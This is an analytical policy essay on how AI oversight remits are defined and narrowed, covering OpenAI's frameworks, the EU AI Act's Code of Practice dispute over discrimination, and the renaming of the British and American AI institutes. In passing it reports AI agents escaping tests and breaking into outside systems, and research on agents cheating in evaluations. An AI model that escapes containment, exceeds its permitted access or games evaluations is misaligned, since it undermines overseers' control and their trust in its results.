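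A developer's safety overseer is well placed to assess a model's ability to manipulate people, because it can require tests before release. Election authorities are better placed to decide what political campaigns may do with the model. OpenAI's campaigning rules can support those authorities, but they don't replace testing the model.

### Biased output

Suppose an employer uses an AI model to rank job applicants, and the model scores people with foreign-sounding names lower. Nobody dies, and no single decision causes great damage, so this isn't a safety risk under the narrow view, even if the model affects a million applicants. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats its work on preventing bias as separate from its work on severe harms.

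On the broad view, this is plainly a safety risk. The White House took a similar position in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. According to Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), the Blueprint treated discrimination and bias as harms that safe systems should avoid. However, some complaints about bias are not about preventing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of safety excludes work that mainly seeks justice for people whom AI has already harmed. A rejected applicant's claim for compensation would belong in a court or tribunal on either view.

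Discrimination law already covers employers' decisions in many countries, which is a good reason to leave them to the existing agencies. But applicants rarely know why they were rejected. *AI Safety* (2024), a critique of the concept, warns that a safety agenda aimed at visible harm can miss people whom a system puts at a disadvantage without their knowledge. An agency that waits for complaints can miss them too. Someone needs to run thousands of matched applications through the hiring model, changing only the names, and an AI overseer may have the access and skill to do it.

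Technical skill does not settle what counts as fair, though. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 60 are qualified in one group and 40 in the other. A tool that picks exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes but selects the groups at different rates. To equalize the rates by picking 50 from each, it would have to reject ten qualified people from one group and accept ten unqualified people from the other. Choosing between these results is a legal and political decision that the discrimination agency or the legislature should make.

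The AI overseer could reasonably measure the differences and leave the discrimination agency to judge whether they are lawful. This would also reduce the political risk that worries supporters of a narrow remit. Solana's example was about who appears in a generated picture of a car mechanic, where no settled legal standard exists. But legislatures have often already banned discrimination in hiring, so an overseer that helps to detect it is not inventing a new political goal.

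### Young users' emotional reliance on chatbots

A 15-year-old might talk to a chatbot for several hours every night and gradually stop seeing friends. This could seriously harm the child, but it isn't a sudden disaster, and a test of dangerous capabilities wouldn't reveal the risk. SB 53's single-incident rule would exclude it. OpenAI's severity test would too, unless someone counted the harm across a very large number of users.

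On the broad view, this counts as a safety risk, but an overseer would still have to establish what the chatbot caused. Lonely teenagers may be more likely to use chatbots, so a link between heavy use and loneliness wouldn't show which came first. An overseer would need to follow users over time, or compare versions of the chatbot that differ in how warmly they respond. The developer holds most of the information needed for both kinds of study, so an ordinary child-protection agency could struggle to do either alone.

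OpenAI (2026) uses "safety" for both kinds of risk in its public policy agenda, but proposes different overseers for each. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing institute, to evaluate the most capable models for severe risks. For young people, it supports separate rules on age checks, risk assessments, parental controls, and crisis response, with independent audits and government enforcement. The agenda includes protection from manipulative interactions but does not mention emotional reliance, so legislators who adopted it would still have to decide whether the audits should cover reliance.

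Similarly, OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility* supports stronger protection for children on social media but argues that AI also needs its own rules. OpenAI's proposals for Europe would require AI providers to identify and reduce risks to minors. The company has an interest in which body oversees child safety, since separate rules for children could keep the subject away from an overseer with power over releases. But the proposals include enforceable duties, so they aren't a way to avoid oversight altogether.

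Separate rules seem sensible for matters like parental controls, which have little to do with biological weapons. They are less suited to training decisions, such as how affectionate a model should be or whether it should encourage users to keep talking. A child-safety auditor might not see the effects of those decisions until millions of people were using the product. OpenAI's SSC could ask for evidence about users' reliance on a model before its release, in keeping with Kolter's view that safety includes mental health. The committee could also ask about adults, because rules that protect only minors would stop covering a dependent user who turned 18.

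## The European dispute over which risks are systemic

OpenAI and Google could each decide whether their safety frameworks covered manipulation, but the European Union's legislators tried to settle such questions for every developer of the most powerful models. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, which include privacy and freedom from discrimination, but the legislators left the detailed list of risks to a code of practice. In March 2025 the code's drafters made it optional for companies to assess the risk of discrimination. Politicians who had negotiated the Act protested that they had never agreed to this.

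### What the definition covers

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Article 3(65), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, sets three conditions for a risk to count as systemic:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
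3. It can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which means that it can spread from a model to the many products that other companies build on it.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do.

This definition is hard to apply to discrimination. Harm to fundamental rights can make a risk systemic, but a hiring tool built on a weak model can discriminate too, so the risk may not be "specific" to the most advanced models.

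EU laws begin with recitals, which explain the articles that follow. Courts use them to interpret an article but don't let them override it. The European Commission's *Recital 110* includes major accidents, harm to democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among systemic risks. A later sentence lists risks that "international approaches" have identified as needing attention. These include weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, but also bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy.

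### Who wrote the Code and what signing it does

Article 56 required the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that would, among other things, identify the types of systemic risk. The Office appointed independent experts to draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and around a thousand companies, researchers, civil society groups and others took part. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025.

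Signing the Code is voluntary. Christoph notes that the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says signatories may rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission will mainly check whether they follow the Code. The Code also affects how the Commission treats companies that have not signed it. They must show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information.

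The Code cannot change the Act, so a court could still find that a company that followed the Code had failed to assess a systemic risk. But the Commission would have trouble justifying a fine against a company for relying on a document the Commission had approved.

### How discrimination became optional

The first draft, from November 2024, required companies to assess six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Discrimination was still on the mandatory list in the second draft, a month later.

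The third draft, in March 2025, listed four mandatory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The drafters moved discrimination to a separate list of risks for "potential consideration". That list also included privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without the subject's consent.

The choice of list made a large practical difference. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained 16 commitments specifically for providers of models with systemic risk. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by a digital rights group, describes some of them. For each mandatory risk, a company had to define levels of severity and say which level would be unacceptable. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the company had identified.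 If a company did not select discrimination, the assessors did not have to ask whether it should have.

The drafters' reasons amount to the following argument:

1. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. Discrimination and similar harms do not result from the capabilities that distinguish the most advanced models.
3. These harms arise mainly when other companies build a model into a product and people use it.
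4. Other laws already deal with them, including the AI Act's own rules for AI systems and the EU's laws on data protection and online platforms.

On this view, a company should have to fully assess such a harm only if it finds that the harm is specific to its model's high-impact capabilities.

The drafters also had a practical reason. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter signed by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights, among others, quotes an explanation that the change would make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a framework many companies already had. The letter replies that almost none of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights or child abuse material. If the drafters took their list from companies' frameworks, those companies indirectly helped define what the regulator would check.

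### Whether a rights risk can be "specific" to advanced models

EU lawyers usually interpret a provision by looking at its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and the law's purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies these methods to a different part of the Code. When applied to Article 3(65), these methods don't all support the same side.

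The ordinary meaning of "systemic" gives the drafters some support. But eight of the Act's negotiators objected in a March 2025 letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They included Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states. They argued that the drafters had confused the test for which models the stricter rules cover with the test for which risks a provider must assess. In their view, the provider of a covered model must assess any systemic risk to health, safety, rights or society, and no further test based on capabilities applies.

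This explanation gives the word "specific" almost no effect. The Act uses capabilities to decide which models it covers, but Article 3(65) also uses them to define the risk. The negotiators quoted the part of the definition that mentions fundamental rights, but not the condition about capabilities. Their letter is good evidence of what they intended, especially since the seven current and former members of Parliament who signed it came from four political groups. A court would still give more weight to the words that the legislature adopted.

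"Specific" makes more sense if it means that a risk grows substantially as models become more capable, rather than that it exists only in the most advanced models. Older models could already write fraudulent emails and help with simple hacking, so under the stricter reading even cyberattacks might not be a systemic risk.

Discrimination can sometimes pass that test. CDT cites research on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. The drafters therefore couldn't safely assume that discrimination never gets worse with capability, though one study of one kind of bias doesn't show that it generally does.

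Recital 110 also favours the critics, because it lists discriminatory content among systemic risks and treats those risks as increasing with a model's reach. The critics rely heavily on its mention of "harmful bias and discrimination", but this is weaker evidence because that sentence only describes what international approaches have identified. Still, legislators would have had little reason to include bias there if they thought it could never be systemic. The European Commission has also given large-scale harmful discrimination as an example of a systemic risk.

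### Harm that happens in someone else's product

The argument that rights harms arise downstream is weaker. By definition, a systemic risk can spread along the value chain, so the harm may occur in other companies' products. The risk from biological weapons also arises downstream, because a model does no harm until someone uses its advice. Under the Act's *Recital 114*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the duties on providers of systemic-risk models apply whether they supply a model alone or as part of a product.

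Suppose 300 software companies build hiring tools on the same model, and the model rates applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. Each company can test its own tool and try to correct the results, but only the developer could retrain the model and fix the problem for all 300.

The drafters have a point that the developer can't know every use. Whether a difference in scores is unlawful may depend on the job, the country and how the employer uses the score. But the developer could still measure the difference and warn the companies that build on its model.

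The claim that other laws cover these harms is mainly an argument about policy. Article 3(65) doesn't exclude a risk because another law deals with it. CDT also found gaps in the laws that the drafters mentioned:

- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require a hiring tool's provider to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by supplying technical information. A bias in the underlying model may not be one of them.
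- European data protection regulators decide case by case whether their law applies to a given model.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The Act's wording gives no good reason to assume that discrimination isn't a systemic risk, though it doesn't make every case of discrimination one. The drafters could justifiably have asked companies to test whether discrimination met the definition, but in the third draft they made even that test largely optional.

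The negotiators also objected that only the legislature may decide the essential rules of an EU law, so a code could not narrow the Act. This objection is stronger against the Code's practical effect than against its legality, because the Code is voluntary and does not change the Act's wording.

### Four specified risks and a duty to look for others

The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, kept the four mandatory risks. It also replaced the optional list with a process that every signatory to the safety chapter must follow:

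1. List the risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to privacy and non-discrimination.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk.
3. Decide which of them are systemic, and treat those in the same way as the four specified risks.

This was a real concession to the critics, since companies must now consider fundamental rights. But the drafters kept their interpretation of Article 3(65). The Code still treats specificity to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, and the company is the first to decide whether a risk has it.

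A company might find that its new model scores applicants with foreign-sounding names 5 percent lower, as its much weaker model did a year earlier. The company could reasonably conclude that this bias does not depend on high-impact capabilities, and do nothing more about it under the Code. If the figure had risen to 10 percent, that conclusion would be harder to defend. A developer might therefore avoid the Code's stricter duties for a bias that its older models shared, even if ten times as many employers now use its models.

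The decision also affects who manages the risk inside the company. The European Commission explains that the Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risks and to provide staff, money and computing power for managing them. If a company decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk, these rules don't require it to put anyone in charge of it.

Little is public about how signatories have applied the duty to look for further risks. They describe their process in reports to the AI Office, but the Code requires them to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The main risks in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are the four that the Code specifies. OpenAI may have considered discrimination and ruled it out, or considered it elsewhere.

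Companies have paid more visible attention to manipulation, which stayed on the mandatory list. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both covered it in frameworks they published after the final Code, though the Code may not have been the reason in both cases.

### What the AI Office has asked about

When the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the Code's four risks as large-scale risks that providers must address. This suggests that the Commission doesn't regard the four as a complete list, although an announcement doesn't settle the legal question.

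The Office's first formal requests focused on other matters. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor the use of models after release. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

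Virkkunen did not mention discrimination when describing the requests, but this is only weak evidence of how the Office interprets its remit. The requests are not public, and Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Several AI agents had also just broken into outside systems, which made security an obvious priority.

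The Office may also have had to choose which risks to focus on. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. If a unit of that size spends most of its time on security, companies may face few questions about discrimination, whatever the Code requires.

The Office has opened a channel through which companies that build on general-purpose models can report the model's provider. One of the 300 software companies in the hiring example could use it to allege that the developer had failed to assess the bias. The Office would then have to consider whether the bias was a systemic risk, or at least decide not to pursue the report.

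The Office has been more assertive about testing. The Commission told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties on systemic risk last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Recital 110 supports this, stating that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life. Soares also reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report about a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

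Companies can rely on narrower wording in the Act itself. Article 2(8) contains a research exemption, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act focuses on products entering the market.

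In the dispute over testing, as in the one over discrimination, the article seems narrow and the recital seems broad. The Commission favours the broad reading on testing, but it approved a Code that gives more weight to the narrow reading on discrimination. Both positions could be right, since the provisions differ, but the Commission can't defend both just by saying that it follows the recitals.

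### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It covers some of the harms that the Code's drafters had made optional. It bans AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably produce such material if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

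The legislature addressed a specific harm directly with this ban, so nobody has to decide whether that harm is "specific to high-impact capabilities". The AI Office enforces the ban against a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model. A national authority usually enforces it against an app that an independent company builds on the same model. The Omnibus extends the Office's exclusive powers, with some exceptions, to systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group.

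The Omnibus does less about discrimination. It lets more companies, including providers of AI models, use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. This makes it harder for a developer to say that privacy law prevents it from checking for bias, but doesn't require it to check. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The Code's drafters had relied partly on those duties to deal with discrimination.

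It also gave the Commission more control over future codes. Originally, the AI Office and the AI Board jointly assessed whether a code was adequate. Under the amended *Article 56*, the Commission makes this assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, can therefore advise against a code that leaves out a risk, but the Commission can approve it anyway. The amended article also drops the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU.

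The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The Office could restore discrimination to the mandatory list or issue guidance on when a rights risk counts as systemic. An updated Code would bind signatories only if they signed it, and they can withdraw at any time, so they have some influence over what the Office proposes.

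## How the British and American institutes' remits were narrowed and redirected

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, used a speech and a press release to end the country's AI Safety Institute's work on bias. A month later, the European Code's drafters made covering discrimination optional. The American institute has since been renamed twice and given a new mission without a vote in Congress. Both institutes lost some subjects and gained others.

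### Four forms of shrinkage

Jurisdictional shrinkage is the loss of matters that an overseer used to cover. Suppose a government institute tests AI models for bias and for their ability to help with hacking and biological weapons. Its remit could shrink in four ways:

- Formal removal: a minister rewrites the institute's mission and leaves out bias.
- Reinterpretation: the mission still mentions "harm to the public", but a new director takes this to mean physical harm and closes the bias project.
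- Lack of means: the only two bias researchers resign, and the institute has no money to replace them.
- Being bypassed: the institute finds that a model is dangerous, but the government decides what to do about the model without asking for the results.

Formal removal is the easiest form to notice because it changes a published text. The other three can leave the mission statement unchanged. A minister can also delete a subject that the institute never studied, which changes very little. To detect shrinkage, an observer therefore has to compare both the institute's mission and its work before and after a change.

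Being bypassed is a borderline case, since the institute can carry on testing. But a body that can't give orders acts mainly by advising, so it loses much of its practical effect if nobody listens.

### When an agency denies its own power

An agency whose powers come from a statute can shrink its remit by deciding that it had read the statute too broadly. Buzbee (2019) calls this statutory abnegation in *Agency Statutory Abnegation In the Deregulatory Playbook*, and found it especially common in 2017 and 2018, under President Donald Trump.

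An agency that would rather not regulate has to defend that choice with evidence, but it can try to avoid this by arguing that the law forbids it to regulate. If a court agrees, a later administration can't take the power back without new legislation. Buzbee nonetheless calls the strategy perilous, because courts have persistently rejected it.

The best-known rejection is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any air pollutant from new cars that, in its judgment, contributes to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. In 1998 the agency's general counsel concluded that it had the power to regulate carbon dioxide. The following year, a group of organisations petitioned it to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. In 2003, under a new president, the EPA refused, arguing that it had no authority to address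 climate change and that using that authority would be unwise even if it had it.

The EPA relied on the Supreme Court's tobacco ruling, which held that Congress would not hand such an important question to an agency by implication. The Court rejected the comparison by five votes to four. The Clean Air Act defines "air pollutant" broadly enough to include greenhouse gases. The majority thought the tobacco case was different because the FDA's statute would have required it to ban cigarettes, which Congress clearly did not want, while the EPA would only have to limit emissions.

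The Court also rejected the EPA's second argument. The agency could decline to act, but only for reasons related to whether the gases endanger people, which was the question in the statute. The Court did not order the EPA to regulate. In 2009, ten years after the petition, the EPA found that the gases endanger public health and welfare.

This precedent would be little help to anyone challenging a change at the British or American AI institute, because neither has its own statute. A minister can drop a subject without claiming that the law requires it. The precedent would be more relevant if Congress created an AI regulator with statutory powers.

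### What the British government removed

When Britain set up its institute in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* lists what the institute covered just before its remit changed: crime and security, but also AI's wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and whether developers' safety measures worked.

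Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle promised in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

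Ten days later Kyle gave Parliament two slightly different explanations. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, he repeated that the institute "will not focus" on bias or freedom of speech (Kyle, 2025). *AI Security Institute*, his written statement of the same day, said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" bias or freedom of speech (Kyle, 2025). The letter suggests a change, while the statement suggests that the government was only describing existing practice more accurately. The statement is hard to reconcile with Sunak's 2023 description of the institute, unless bias had been in the remit without ever being a priority.

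Both documents leave some room for interpretation. An institute that doesn't "focus" on bias could still measure it occasionally. "Freedom of speech" is more ambiguous, because Sunak had mentioned misinformation, not free speech. The government may have meant that the institute should not judge people's lawful opinions, or that it should avoid false political content altogether.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the British institute's scope. He said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with the bias-related harms the government had promised to tackle. He pointed to earlier scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking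 charity, objected that the government risked leaving decisions about training data to the most powerful internet platforms.

Kyle wrote in his letter that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. These programmes may be useful, but neither is an obvious replacement for a body that tests leading models before release. The government moved work on bias to officials who are less likely to find out what an unreleased model does.

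The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home office, the interior ministry, to study crimes such as the use of AI to make child abuse images. Kyle instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights. He kept loss of control within its remit, warning in the letter that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals who misuse them.

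No legislature took part in the decision. Kyle's statement to Parliament begins its explanation with "I am renaming", and he did have the power to do so himself. Parliament was kept informed through the letter and the statement but was not asked to approve anything.

### Whether the British institute's work changed

The institute's publications support Kyle's promise to a fair degree. Bias was a small part of its early work. It was among the case studies in the institute's February 2024 description of its approach to evaluations, but the test results that followed in May covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous agents and the strength of models' safeguards. When the name changed, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start".

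After the change, the institute continued to study some of AI's social effects. Its researchers helped run the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is research on misinformation, even if it isn't called that, so the institute evidently did not think the exclusion of "freedom of speech" ruled it out.

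The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that about a third of the British people surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Neither this survey nor the persuasion study fits easily under crime or national security, although a hostile government could exploit persuasive models.

The institute also continued to work on loss of control. While at the institute, Tomek Korbak, one of the safety employees OpenAI later fired, co-led a 2025 paper on monitoring AI systems by reading their written reasoning. The institute's cyber tests of AI agents in July 2026 were part of the same line of research.

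Kyle's promise therefore holds up reasonably well for severe risks, and better than critics might have expected for social ones. It holds up less well for bias, the subject he named. Publications also can't show which projects the institute would have started under its old remit. A researcher who wanted to compare how models treat job applicants of different backgrounds had a good argument for funding in 2024, but a much weaker one after Kyle's announcement.

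Whether the social research survives also depends on how the institute's leaders interpret a vague instruction. They have interpreted it generously so far, but a minister could overrule them as easily as Kyle changed the institute's name.

### What the American centre gained and lost

The US AI Safety Institute began in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Commerce Department. MeriTalk summarises its aim as leading American efforts on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. In its original announcement, the department also assigned the institute work on authenticating AI-generated content and on testing environments where researchers could study emerging risks and known harms.

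In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it six tasks, which the nonprofit SSTI lists:

1. Develop guidelines for measuring and improving AI security, and help industry to develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security.
3. Compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign systems.
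4. Look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors.
5. Work with other federal agencies on methods and evaluations.
6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The first two tasks and the fifth continue much of the institute's earlier work. Representative Obernolte, who wants to write the centre into law, told a hearing that it has had "many of the same functions" under both administrations. The third and fourth tasks focus far more on foreign competitors than the 2023 description did.

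The sixth task makes the centre an advocate as well as a tester. If a European regulator proposed a strict rule based on one of the centre's findings about an American model, the centre's mission might require it to argue against the rule. The centre is also supposed to be industry's main point of contact in the government. A body can both test and advocate, but its staff may hesitate to publish findings that foreign regulators could use.

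The centre's mission is also to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The words "such as" leave the list open, but "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that nobody has yet shown in practice, and in mid-2025 some officials might have put loss of control in that category. The escapes of AI agents in 2026 have made this reading difficult to defend. In October the centre took up the risk again without any amendment to its mission. It joined the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

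Some people who want more oversight supported the new mission. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed its attention to security flaws and to both domestic and foreign models. The group added that lawmakers would have to give the centre enough resources and authority.

Other parts of NIST cover some of the subjects missing from the new mission. In a presentation to the agency's advisory committee, NIST (2026) described how its Information Technology Laboratory evaluates deepfakes and runs a programme on AI's positive and negative impacts. This division of labour looks sensible, except that the centre holds the privileged access to developers' models.

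The same presentation shows that the centre was still doing a good deal of safety research. Agreements with three leading developers gave it access to models before and after release, and waived the usual terms of service so that staff could try to break the safeguards. It chaired a task force on national security risks with members from the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, among others. It had also published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. But its official focus areas, which gave little sign of this research, were supporting the adoption of American AI, shaping the international environment for it, tracking competition with China, and making American AI secure.

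### Testing Chinese models for political narratives

The White House's AI Action Plan added to the centre's work in July 2025. One of its more than 90 recommendations was that the centre evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results where appropriate.

In 2025 the centre compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones on ability, cost, security and how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated these narratives about four times as often as the American models. NIST later listed "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives" among the centre's testing work.

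The Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The government was asking one part of NIST to measure misleading political content in Chinese models while the agency removed the topic of misinformation from its general guidance. The government did not name another body to advise organisations on misinformation from other sources.

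The distinction between the two is defensible. A foreign government that can influence what millions of Americans read through a chatbot may be a security threat, and the centre can check a model's answers against a known list of official claims. Misinformation in general is harder to define, and a government that tests for it at home may end up judging its own critics. However, an American developer could also train a model to favour a party or a company, and the test would not detect that because it covers only Chinese narratives.

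This change is better described as redirection than as shrinkage, because the centre's remit grew to include a kind of political content and the White House chose whose content that would be.

### New names with the same tasks

Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

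This renaming changed almost nothing else. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Since the new term replaces the old one, there is no good reason to read "super intelligence" literally. A literal reading would exclude nearly everything the centre tests from its remit, because most AI systems are nowhere near superhuman in general.

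The centre's choice of subjects supports this. In October it released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the questions have both harmless and dangerous uses, and that the government chose chemistry from a range of national security subjects. Scale tried the test on about 30 leading models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The original institute was set up to do this kind of evaluation.

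The international network that connects such institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when Araujo and colleagues described preparations for its first meeting in November 2024. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and has published a list of key practices on NIST's website under that name. The new name describes methods, so members that disagree about which risks count as safety can still belong to the network, but it does not specify what they will measure.

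### Decisions the government made without the centre

The centre's written tasks stayed the same through 2026, but it lost leaders, publicity and influence. That summer, Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that the centre was only peripherally involved in two of the administration's decisions. One was to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the other was to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

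The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic's models. According to Transformer, the real contest was among people the president listens to, including the chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and a former White House adviser on AI. The centre's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do. His staff seem to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but their results appear to have had little effect.

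The centre lost no formal power here, because its mission never allowed it to restrict a model and neither officials nor companies have to follow its advice. But when the government was deciding whether a model was too dangerous to leave in general use, it had a team of specialists whose job was to answer that question. The centre's findings may have influenced some of the people involved without anyone reporting it.

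Transformer also notes that the published safety documents for these models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because the centre shares many of its results with developers confidentially. Neither body can give orders, but the British institute has more influence, partly because of its connections. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director in late 2025 came from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute's move towards security may have led it to drop its work on bias while bringing it closer to decision-makers.

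The American centre's lack of resources made it easier to ignore. The administration removed one director, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April 2026, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. Paul Christiano, who was the centre's head of AI safety that summer, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September.

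The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times that. Its figure for the centre is higher because it includes half of a $10 million government loan that the centre can spend over two years.

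In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the halt either began after that assessment or did not cover every Chinese model. The centre still issues general guidance, including a draft on how to measure how much AI helps someone attempting a dangerous task. The main loss to the public is the results for particular models, which a customer or a state regulator would need.

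The Commerce Secretary also has some control over the centre's access. In 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the secretary's directives. In May the Commerce Department removed a section about the three agreements from its website without explanation.

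In October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The four-member force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is meant to coordinate the federal government's work on AI (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). The centre already coordinates federal testing for national security risks. The two roles could fit together if the force sets policy and the centre supplies the evidence, but the government has not explained how they will divide the work.

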